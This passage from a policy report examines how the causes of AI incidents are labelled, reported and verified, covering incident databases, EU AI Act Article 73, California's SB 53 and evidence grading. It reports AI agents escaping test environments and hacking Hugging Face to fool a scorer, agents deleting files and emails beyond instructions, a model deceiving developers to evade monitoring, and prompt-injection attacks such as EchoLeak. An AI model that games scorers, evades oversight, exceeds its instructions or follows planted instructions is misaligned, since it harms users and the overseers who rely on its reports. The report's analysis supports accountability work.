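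Richards and colleagues warn against generalizing these figures to AI incidents outside the database. Their study examined who responded but didn't assess whether the blame was correct, so it cannot show how often liability falls on the wrong party.

A 2023 case shows how lawmakers can overlook one of the actors in an incident. Students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The police recovered no images, which made it hard to trace their creators. State lawmakers promised to criminalize creating and sharing such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a similar federal bill, but a criminal penalty achieves little if nobody can identify the offender. Richards and colleagues argue that the debate over deepfakes concentrated on perpetrators and neglected the social media companies that let people post anonymously.

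The argument is sound for anonymous public posts but fits Westfield less well, because witnesses there had seen the images in private group chats. The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, also partly closes the gap by requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Nobody has measured how much harm the earlier focus on perpetrators allowed.

Causal labels based on thin evidence can also lead regulators to focus on developers. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* attributes 83% of workplace incidents to a mismatch between an AI system's traits and the traits workers wanted, such as an imaginative system used for a task that called for a practical one. It finds that 74% of the mismatched tasks could be attributed to developers and recommends changes to how companies train them.

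A language model read news reports and judged whether each incident would still have happened if the system had had the opposite trait, but nobody tested this. The developers were 197 people surveyed about the traits they would prefer, and they had not built the failed systems. Consulting workers may well be good advice, but a regulator should not read the 74% as a measure of who was at fault.

### Attacks that researchers show and harm that people suffer

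Wang and colleagues' catalogue shows how a count of causes could misdirect research money. It separates incidents that harmed someone in ordinary use from attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products:

| | Real-world harm | Researchers' demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| No attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Attacker involved | 10 | 88 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

Across all 199 eligible incidents, the cause behind prompt injection was the most common, at 41%. Yet prompt injection accounts for only 3% of the incidents with real-world harm. In those, the agent most often acted on the wrong target (23 incidents), such as a live database instead of a test copy, or had authority that nobody had limited (21).

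Whether an incident was an attack or an accident affects which safeguards work. Many defences against prompt injection look for planted instructions, which accidents don't contain. In the rebuilt incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions but did in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. A company that bought only a filter for malicious text would have little protection against most of the harm in the catalogue.

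In Wang and colleagues' tests, requiring a simulated user to confirm risky actions prevented all harm. But GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. Adding such a safeguard in the wrong place therefore means fewer completed tasks, even if it does no other damage.

The labels are reliable enough for this comparison. In the second round of labelling, 6 of the 72 labels for whether an attacker was present did not match. Even if all six incidents had involved an attacker, 56 of the 72, or 78%, would still have had none. Incidents without an attacker are also increasing faster, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with one rose from 50 to 59.

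The incident counts do not show that research on prompt injection is wasted. Security researchers try to find attacks before criminals use them, so their demonstrations should differ from past accidents. The catalogue also probably undercounts successful attacks, because a company notices at once when its database disappears but may never notice that someone has copied it. A rare attack could also do more damage than many small accidents. Wang and colleagues counted incidents and did not measure budgets, so the claim that money is going to the wrong place is an argument rather than a finding, though it is a good argument for spending more on accidents.

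### How a rare cause comes to look common

Mistakes in labelling do not simply cancel out. Suppose one cause, such as poisoned training data, lies behind 2% of incidents. Labellers recognise it in 80% of the cases where it is present, and they wrongly apply the label to 10% of the rest. The share of incidents that end up with the label is:

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.016 + 0.098 = 0.114

In a database of 1,000 incidents, 114 would be labelled with this cause, but only 16 of those labels would be right. The cause would appear to lie behind 11.4% of incidents, almost six times its true share of 2%. Labellers would wrongly add the label more often than they wrongly omit it because 980 of the incidents don't have this cause and only 20 do.

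This can reverse priorities. Suppose a second cause, missing backups, causes 10% of incidents. Labellers again catch 80% of the true cases, but because missing backups are easier to recognise, they wrongly apply the label to only 1% of the rest. Missing backups would then appear to cause 8.9% of incidents. A funder who ranked the two causes by their apparent shares would put poisoned data first, although missing backups cause five times as many incidents.

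Wrong labels also distort trends. If the true share of poisoned data doubled to 4%, the labelled share would rise only from 11.4% to 12.8%, so a serious increase would look small. If the true share stayed at 2% but publicity made labellers suspect poisoning more often, and they wrongly applied the label to 15% of other incidents, the labelled share would jump to 16.3%, a rise of more than 40% caused entirely by the change in labelling.

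A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the distortion:

true share = (labelled share − false-label rate) / (detection rate − false-label rate)

Here that gives (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02. In practice the error rates are uncertain too. Suppose a team finds the poisoning label on 10 of 100 incidents that thorough investigations have traced to other causes. The false-label rate is then probably between about 5.5% and 17%, and the formula gives a true share between zero and about 8%. That range is wide, but it excludes the 11.4% obtained from a simple count, and it gives a funder reason not to rank poisoning above a cause of 5% of incidents.

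The error rates in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for the main incident databases. The invented rates are plausible, though, since 17 of the 72 root causes did not match in Wang and colleagues' second round of labelling. Some causes in their catalogue are also very rare, with an agent's botched recovery from an error accounting for 2 of the 199 eligible incidents and manipulation in conversation for 1. Wrongly adding two incidents to either cause would at least double its count.

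### The case for using rough causes

An incident can deserve attention before anyone has proved its cause. The Waymo case began with a single news story. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt and one incident as the evidence. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already.

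NHTSA did not know why the car had passed the bus, but it did not need to know that to investigate. It followed up with a formal demand for records, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and other cases emerged. If the alarm had been false, the agency and Waymo would have lost some staff time. Waiting for a proven cause would have taken more than a year, since the cause of the later incidents is still under investigation.

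Rough data can also reveal patterns that do not depend on the technical cause. Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to find that companies seldom explain themselves, and that finding hardly depends on whether the news stories were right about the software.

Requiring proof of the cause could also reduce the number of reports. Contributors to the database need only give a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. A victim can usually do this but could rarely prove the cause without the company's records. If editors required proof, companies that kept their logs secret might disappear from the database. This seems likely, but nobody appears to have measured how many reports a stricter rule would deter.

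Investigating a suspected cause requires less evidence than making a lasting decision based on it. On November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. Three days earlier, it had expanded SMART, an AI tool for planning the use of airspace, to all 22 of its en route regions. Officials blamed overloaded network equipment and said SMART was not connected to the failure, and Reuters reported that a contractor's router might be at fault. The cause remained unproven, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026). The timing was a good reason to check whether SMART had overloaded the network, but not to cancel the tool. If the officials were right, cancelling it would have left a faulty router in place.

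How much certainty a decision needs depends on what a mistake would cost and how easily someone could reverse it:

| Use of the stated cause | Is an uncertain cause good enough? | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry or demanding records | Yes | Staff lose some time, and the records help correct the mistake |
| Warning other users, or pausing a system briefly | Usually | People take an unnecessary precaution until someone lifts it |
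| Ranking causes or dividing research money | Only with a range | A well-known cause may crowd out a more common one |
| Declaring a repair complete | No | The same harm recurs while everyone believes it is fixed |
| Imposing a permanent rule or ban | Rarely | The rule restricts the wrong people and leaves the cause alone |
| Assigning liability or punishment | No | Someone pays for another party's failure, which that party has less reason to fix |

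When the cause remains uncertain, a regulator can look for a measure that would help whichever explanation is right. A working backup would have saved the Swedish television season whether a person or an agent had deleted it. A check on the age of the satellite images might have spared the school in Minab whether an officer or a program had put it on the target list.

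## What the law now requires a report to say about cause

Unlike reporters and database editors, regulators can order a company to explain an incident when the cause is unclear. Several laws now require companies to explain AI incidents. They mostly require the company to give officials a first explanation within days, and they let it decide how to investigate the cause. None appears to require a test that could prove the company's explanation wrong.

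### Europe's duty for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", including those used for hiring, credit scoring and marking students' work. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of such a system, which is the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

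The provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, or 2 days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or broke the law across several countries.

This causal link is about whether the AI system was involved, not why it failed. If a bank's scoring program rejects thousands of creditworthy applicants, the provider can establish the link on the first day by looking at the decisions, without knowing whether the training data, a recent update or the bank's own settings caused the rejections.

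According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission asks in its reporting template "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report first and a complete one later, but sets no deadline for the complete one.

In practice, nobody owes such a report yet. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems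 already on the market by December 2, 2027 will face the high-risk obligations only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Even then, Article 73 will not cover many of the incidents that make the news. A hotel's booking agent is not on the list of high-risk uses. Cars are on a separate list of products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few articles of the Act to that list, and Article 73 is not one of them, so a crash like the one in Tempe would not require a report under it. Machinery has moved to the same list, but the Commission must write equivalent reporting rules into machinery law by August 2028, so an accident like the one with the can of bear repellent might eventually require a report.

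### A cause that decides whether there is a report

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a "but for" test, under which a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have occurred without it. The wording is loose, but it seems closer to a civil court's standard than to the stricter one that Australian transport investigators use. Indirect causes count too. In one of the draft's examples, a program wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

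The draft then excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. The aim is reasonable, since a provider cannot answer for everything people do with its product, but the provider itself decides whether the exclusion applies, before any authority has seen the evidence. When Amazon blamed user error for its cloud outage, readers could compare that explanation with what the Financial Times' sources had said. A provider that blames user error for an incident with a high-risk system might file nothing, and the authority would have no explanation to check.

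The word "unexpected" offers some protection against this. If doctors in five hospitals misread the same screen in the same way, the same mistake at a sixth is hardly unexpected, and the provider should report it. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and the provider may be the only one with records from all six hospitals.

The Act lets anyone who suspects a breach lodge a complaint, so people other than the provider can also give the authorities evidence. Accounts from several parties are valuable even when they describe the same event. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had submitted. A hospital's complaint could likewise include details missing from the provider's report, such as what the doctor saw on the screen.

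The exclusion for user error may still change. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the draft came out on September 26, 2025, and was open for comment until November 7. The Commission appears not to have published a final version as of early December 2026.

The most useful rule for establishing a cause concerns preserving evidence. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, new settings, overwritten training data and edited logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found with their restored simulations that small changes can matter a great deal. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, however,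 so if they are slow to respond, the original system may be gone before anyone outside the company has examined it.

### General-purpose models

Since August 2, 2025, the EU has separately required providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These are the most capable models, whose failures could do damage on a large scale. The article that creates the duty, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report "relevant information" and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it does not mention causes.

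The question about causes comes from a code of practice that explains how providers can meet their obligations. Ezell and colleagues write that the code's third draft called for providers to report the "chain of events" and carry out a "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to base it on.

Asking for both a chain of events and a root cause analysis is sensible because a report can get one right and the other wrong. Logs can largely establish the chain of events, but a root cause analysis is an interpretation. OpenAI's first account of the attack on Hugging Face was right that its agents had broken in, but its explanation of why they did it needed correcting.

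Without an agreed method, almost any explanation could pass as a root cause analysis. One company might rerun the incident with the suspected cause removed, as Anthropic eventually did with Claude Mythos 5. Another might repeat what the model wrote about its own beliefs, as Anthropic did at first. Both could present their answers as root cause analyses, so the official reading them would need to ask how each company reached its answer.

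The Commission has since published a template for these reports, and it makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may slightly ease companies' fear of liability.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that count:

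- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

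The fourth kind does not require any harm, but it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to bring it out.

These definitions include causes, so a developer can't decide that an injury is reportable without first deciding that, for example, a loss of control produced it. The fourth kind is the hardest to judge because it depends on the purpose of the model's actions, which companies have explained least reliably. OpenAI first said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. That looks much less like deceiving a developer than the later finding that they did it to fool the scorer. Whether either purpose would qualify is debatable, given the exclusion for evaluations and the requirement of a higher catastrophic risk. But a developer that settled on the first explanation would have had less reason to think it owed California a report.

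New York's RAISE Act, in its final amended form, adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version covered only incidents tied to disasters, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The final version also covers deception that has not yet hurt anyone, which is difficult to judge. Sharing a definition should also make reports from the two states easier to compare.

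Federal law imposes no equivalent duty. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define many terms, including "failure modes", "misuse" and "accidents", and create a path to federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor supports that approach and advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments have decades of experience collecting them and companies object less.

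This advice is politically sensible, but following it would distort any count of causes. A federal collection that began with security would miss most incidents without an attacker, and such incidents account for most of the real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. Attacks would dominate the collection's early statistics. McGregor suggests that governments label such data as AI *security* incident data, which would help if people who quote the totals keep the label.

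### Early reports and settled causes

Officials need to hear about dangerous incidents quickly. Under Article 73, a European authority has seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures, such as ordering a recall. If the law required the cause to be settled before a report was filed, the report might arrive too late to help. The NTSB, for example, took 20 months to publish its findings on the Tempe crash.

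Quick explanations are less reliable. Outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motive 36 days after OpenAI gave it. If a 15-day limit had started on the day OpenAI identified its models as the attackers, the report would have contained that first explanation, and the authority would have had to decide on measures with no other explanation available.

The EU tries to correct early mistakes about cause by asking for a second, complete report, but this works only if providers file it. Suppose 100 providers file first reports, 30 of which name the wrong cause, and only 60 of those providers later file a complete report. If a complete report always corrects the mistake, and providers that named the wrong cause are as likely to file one as the rest, 12 of the 30 mistakes will remain on record. More will remain if companies are slower to file when the correction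 is embarrassing. A deadline for the complete report would reduce this problem, though a difficult investigation might need an extension.

Even a first report can include facts that later help test a claim about the cause. Sidhu and colleagues find that the Commission asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection. Dates can be strong evidence, as in the disputes over the Tea breach and Waymo's school bus violations. But the Commission does not define the end date, so it could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If the harm stopped a week before the repair, the repair probably did not address the cause, but a form with only one end date would not show this.

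The Commission also asks for the product's serial or batch number and its software version. Anyone who wants to reconstruct an incident needs the model's version, but public reports about agents seldom include it.

### Open questions and fixed categories

A hotel could answer the open question "What is the likely cause?" with "The agent mistook real reservations for test bookings." That answer is true but nearly useless, because it restates the accident. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

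Two other frameworks, neither binding, call for categories of cause from the start. One is the OECD's 2025 common reporting framework. Its 29 criteria include whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and they let the reporter describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system separately. Someone filing the hotel's report would have to consider the booking tool as well as the agent. The criteria also cover how autonomous the system was and whether several AI systems interacted, which would have been essential information in a report on the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests.

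The other framework began in 2024, when Dixon and Frase called for reports to disclose a standard set of information. Their 2025 follow-up, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes what those reports should contain. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the reports would cover near misses as well as harm, and give the type of incident, its context and technical documentation, including developers' descriptions of their models and training data. Those descriptions might have let the people who labelled Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" see how much Arabic the system was trained on. Such documents describe a system in general, so they could show that Arabic was scarce in the training data, but not that more of it would have prevented this particular mistake.

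Fixed categories make reports easier to compare and count, and they can prompt reporters to consider causes they might otherwise miss. They also make it easy to record a guess. An employee filling in the hotel's form on the second day might choose "human error" because a colleague had given the agent its instructions. In free text, the same employee could write that nobody had checked the booking tool yet. If the form has no way to mark a cause as uncertain, a guess will look the same in the statistics as a cause that somebody has tested.

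The better format depends on the report's purpose. An authority deciding whether to open an inquiry can work with two honest paragraphs, but a researcher comparing a thousand incidents needs categories. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that regulators have not agreed on whether reports should support causal analysis or only identify incidents worth investigating further.

### What an outsider could check

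None of the three enacted laws would let an outsider tell from a report whether the stated cause is right:

| Rules | What they ask about cause | Status in December 2026 | Could an outsider check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | A likely cause first, the root cause later | Begins in practice in December 2027 | No; reports go to authorities |
| EU, general-purpose models | The chain of events and a root cause analysis (third draft of the code) | Duty applies | No; reports go to the AI Office |
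| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Whether the event fits one of four definitions | Enacted | No; reports go to officials |
| H.R. 9333 | To be settled; the bill would first define terms | Bill | Unknown |
| OECD's criteria | Direct cause or contributing factor, then categories | Voluntary | Only in part, even if someone publishes the report |
| Georgetown's components | The type of incident, with technical documentation | Proposal | In part, if someone publishes the documents |

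In Europe, the secrecy is partly deliberate. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and the integrity of their investigations, and Article 73 contains no provision for publishing incident reports. The AI Office must publish certain decisions about systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The published notice gives the parties' names, the main content of the decision and any penalties. But these decisions concern whether a company broke the law, so one could find that a provider reported an incident too late without explaining why its system failed.

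McGregor adds that governments do not yet have the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data on a large scale. Even if the law allowed publication, someone would have to build and maintain the database.

Officials are much better placed than outsiders to check a cause. European authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can also obtain its source code if they need it to assess compliance with the Act and other checks have proved insufficient. If a bank's system runs on another company's model and the national authority cannot get the information it needs, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days of a request. For the systems it supervises, the office can also inspect premises, order companies to explain how their systems work and make them keep their records. A company that gives it incorrect or misleading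 answers can be fined.

With these powers, an authority could repeat a company's test or run one the company had avoided, but the Act does not require it to do either. A European authority could therefore accept a mistaken root cause in good faith and close the case, leaving no public record of the explanation or the mistake.

### The Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of the European rules may come from incidents that have already been widely reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly responded by asking both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission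 planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. As of December 5, these were still plans.

The Commission may not have authority over the incidents. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the reporting duty may not apply to accidents during a laboratory's tests, even when the agents harm an outside company.

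Neither company's answers to the Commission appear to be public, and no authority seems to have published a serious-incident report under any of these laws. To understand why the agents attacked, outsiders still rely on accounts that the companies, the victims and invited investigators published without a regulator's order.

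## What evidence a report should carry

Because authorities publish so little, outsiders will mostly judge a stated cause by the evidence the report includes. No published standard covers all the evidence outsiders need. Ezell and colleagues have proposed which records to keep, Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a reporting form, and Wei and Heim have compared reporting schemes in nine American industries. The confidence grades, the rule about rival causes and the worked example below are new, untested suggestions that build on this work.

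### Records that could test a cause

Ezell and colleagues match each of their three kinds of factor to the records an investigator would need:

| Kind of factor | Example | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: design choices that stay the same from one use to the next | A change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it raise "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), design documents, a log of changes, and logs from the software around the model |
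| Contextual: conditions of the particular task | A support agent gives generic advice because a usage limit stops it from reading the customer's order history | The user's request, everything the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, errors and state |
| Cognitive: flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans to write it again | The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions |

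The agent's reasoning, its actions and the timestamps can also help identify system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for visible flaws in behaviour, because they do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot, illustrates why records matter in an incident report. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Outsiders know that Copilot's filters let the email through, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as an attack and followed them anyway. Clearer labelling of untrusted text might solve the first problem but would do little about the second. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, along with the model's reasoning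 and outputs. To judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, the investigator would also need the log of changes.

Ezell and colleagues' framework has no separate category for the organisation. It draws on an aviation scheme that includes supervision and management, but its own categories stop at the agent's design, so Uber's decision to put only one person in each test car would not fit any of them. Sidhu and colleagues fill much of this gap by asking companies to preserve approvals, records of the risks they accepted, and the routes staff could use to raise a concern.

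Publishing all of this would expose users and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues propose publishing only part of it. The incident report would give the exact model and system version, any non-sensitive settings, a description of each tool, and logs with personal details removed. The developer would keep the complete logs, the change log, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident, and would show them to investigators on request.

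Companies often delete logs too soon for this to work. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If the agent cancelled the booking in March and the guest found out on arriving at the hotel in June, a 30-day log would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents make purchases or handle financial decisions, and extending storage whenever an investigation needs it. To make that extension possible, staff have to suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident, before they know whether it was serious.

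### Details that reporters leave out

Wang and colleagues found that public reports about agents seldom include the model and its version, the system prompt, the software that runs the agent, the earlier conversation, or the tool output just before the harmful action. Any of these can change the diagnosis of the root cause.

A report should name the model version so that readers can tell whether the fault is likely to remain. Anthropic's agent Cowork destroyed a user's files while reorganising documents that the computer had moved to Apple's online storage. Cowork copied the empty placeholders left on the computer, then deleted the originals. At least four of the five models in Wang and colleagues' main tests repeated this mistake, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not. A reader who knows only that "Claude" deleted the files can't tell which of these models was involved.

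Tool output can show whether the agent had the information it needed. In the rebuilt Cowork incident, the agent received a file list that gave the files' size as zero bytes, but it didn't use this warning sign. Without that list, a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent needed more information.

The earlier conversation can matter just as much. One user told an assistant running on OpenClaw, a program for personal agents, to only suggest which emails to delete. The assistant later shortened its record of the conversation, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Someone who saw only the instruction and the deletions would say the assistant had disobeyed. The full session suggests that the cause was how the software shortens conversations, which needs a different fix.

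A report should also give the version number of each tool, because a tool can change after a user approves it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an attack that exploits this. Agents caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a digital fingerprint of the tool's description. If a report gives only the tool's name, a reader could not detect such a change.

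An explanation can fail because it omits a single detail of how the product displays content. Some of the rebuilt attacks produced the harm only after the researchers added such a detail, like having images display automatically.

If a detail is unavailable, the author should say why. Kumar and colleagues mark a field as unknown when the source does not establish the answer, which is better than a blank that readers may take for "no". It would be even more useful to distinguish details the company has but has not published from details nobody kept, because a regulator or court could obtain only the unpublished ones.

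### Scales from medicine, intelligence and aviation

Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient have a similar problem, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Many assess reports of side effects with a scale developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The review *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* describes its grades. All of the upper grades require that the timing makes sense. For "probable", other explanations must also be unlikely, and the patient's response to stopping the drug must be clinically reasonable. For "certain", no disease or other drug can explain the reaction, and if necessary the reaction must have returned when the patient took the drug again.

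The grades below these are "possible", for a reaction that something else could also explain, and "unlikely". The scale also has two grades for inadequate evidence. A case is "conditional" while doctors are waiting for more data, and "unassessable" if the information is insufficient or contradictory.

Most of this applies well to software. Repairing a tool and watching whether the mistakes stop is like withdrawing the drug. Rebuilding the incident with the suspected fault in place is like giving the drug again, except that nobody has to risk a second injury. Researchers have adapted the scale to treatments other than drugs. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* considered withdrawal only where it applied, and judged local reactions mainly by their relation to the treatment site.

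However, the requirement about other possible causes needs to change. A doctor lowers the grade if another drug could explain the reaction, which makes sense when one drug would be enough to cause it. In the hotel's case, the shortened records and the lack of a confirmation step may both have been necessary for the loss, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The grade should drop only for a rival cause, which is an explanation that, if true, would make the named cause unnecessary.

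The WHO scale is for single cases. UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that the centre judges groups of reports by different criteria, which the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. AI databases should also judge single cases and groups of reports separately, since a pattern across ten hotels would justify a warning but would not show what happened at an eleventh.

American intelligence analysts state how likely something is and separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based largely on the quality of their information. An analyst can therefore judge an explanation likely but have low confidence in it because it comes from one unnamed source. Separate ratings would have suited the first day of the Swedish television story, when deletion by an AI seemed plausible but the only evidence for it came from Aftonbladet's informants.

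Aviation's "probable cause" is less useful as a grade. The NTSB states it at the end of an investigation, so it doesn't help someone writing a report on the second day, and the same phrase can describe findings backed by very different amounts of evidence. The Australian threshold of about 66% is more exact, but few people investigating an AI incident could say whether an explanation was 60% or 70% likely.

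### Five grades for a cause

A scale for AI incidents could avoid percentages and tie each grade to evidence that a reader can look for:

| Grade | Evidence for or against the cause | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | An identified source proposes it, and the timing fits | The author lists them |
| Probable | Records from the incident connect it to the harm | The author gives evidence against each main rival |
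| Established | Records connect it to the harm, and the harm stops or becomes much rarer when someone removes it in a test | Records or tests exclude every known rival |
| Contradicted | Records show it was absent, or a test shows that most of the harm happens without it | The author names the best remaining explanation |
| Cannot be determined | Nobody can obtain the record that would settle the question, and the author identifies that record | The author lists those still open |

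"Contradicted" and "cannot be determined" mean the same here as when a checker applies them to someone else's claim. An author who expects more evidence soon should keep the grade at "possible" and say what evidence is missing.

On this scale, Microsoft's crash-dump explanation for its stolen key would have rated only "possible", and security teams elsewhere would have known they were acting on a theory.

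The author should state next to each grade who has seen the underlying records. A cause that a company established alone deserves less trust than one that outsiders tested with full access, even if both meet the same requirements.

The grade also doesn't measure how important a cause is. Organisational causes will often reach only "probable", because nobody can repeat the same period under different management to test them. A company that fixed only its "established" causes would therefore mostly fix software, even if organisational causes mattered more.

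People will sometimes disagree about grades. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors applied another medical scale to 37 published cases. Their overall kappa was only 0.43, and pairs of assessors chose the same grade for between 57% and 97% of the cases. Agreement on a new scale for AI would probably be no better at first. Two people should therefore grade each cause separately and, if their grades differ, publish both alongside the evidence.

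Incident catalogues already publish grades, but usually not for how well the evidence supports a stated cause. Kumar and colleagues rate 457 of their 487 records "high-confidence" and 30 "medium-confidence". A record can be rated medium when the original source is unavailable and a secondary report is used instead. They explain that meeting their requirements links a record to a source but doesn't independently prove it. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR grades how far agents overstepped their task and deceived people, and warns that the limited public material makes grading harder. A high grade in either catalogue is therefore no reason to believe a stated cause.

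### How much weight a postmortem deserves

When Wang and colleagues chose incidents to rebuild, they ranked evidence from strongest to weakest: a company's own postmortem, a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account, and news stories alone. This order makes sense for choosing what to rebuild, because a postmortem usually has the most detail, but it would be a poor way to judge who is right about the cause.

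A company with good logs is normally the best source on what happened. It is a weaker source on why it happened, as OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive showed, and is weaker still if its explanation clears its product of blame. In the Replit case, the victim's complaint about the shared database pointed to a more useful remedy than the agent's confession did.

Ranking the evidence for each claim separately would be better. Logs should count for more than memories of the events, and controlled tests for more than opinions about the cause. An admission that damages the company, such as OpenAI's disclosure of the warnings its staff had received, deserves more weight than a denial that protects it. If a postmortem names a cause without evidence, the grade should be "possible", the same as for a commentator's theory.

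A company's engineers can raise the grade by publishing the relevant part of the log, which strangers on social media cannot do. Companies may still feel that the grading treats their engineers no better than those strangers.

### Updates, corrections and access

The form that Sidhu and colleagues propose would make it easier to track how an explanation changes. A shared number links the first report to later ones, and each is timestamped automatically. Reporters mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. The form has one box for the system's behaviour, with instructions to avoid causal explanations, and another for suspected causes, so a reader can accept the account of events while doubting the cause.

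Reporters can tick several suspected factors on the form but cannot record how strong the evidence is for each, so the form needs an evidence grade beside every tick. The form also defines the end of an incident as the day the system returned to normal. A second date, for when the harm stopped, would show cases in which the harm ended before the repair.

When an explanation turns out to be wrong, the author should leave it visible, mark it as withdrawn and date the change. Database editors update records by hand, so the author should also send them the correction. Both steps take little effort, and either would have reduced the confusion after Tea's second breach.

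Evidence needs protection because the people who hold it may alter it, deliberately or by accident. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change can be detected, and recording who opens them. Engineers under pressure to restore a service may overwrite the settings that caused the failure, so they should copy the whole system before they repair it.

For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose giving outside investigators secure access to the model version involved, either on the company's premises or through a special connection. Because developers often retire old models, they would need to keep a working copy until the investigation ends, or nobody could repeat the tests.

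Cause and blame belong in separate documents. An investigator can record that an employee approved a payment without deciding whether the employee was careless. McGregor credits this attitude for aviation's reporting systems, arguing that people report failures because they know the purpose is to prevent a repeat. The separation is never complete, since "the duty manager did not pass on the warning" implicates someone even without naming them. In a good report, the investigator also asks why passing it on depended on one person.

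### Who should collect the reports

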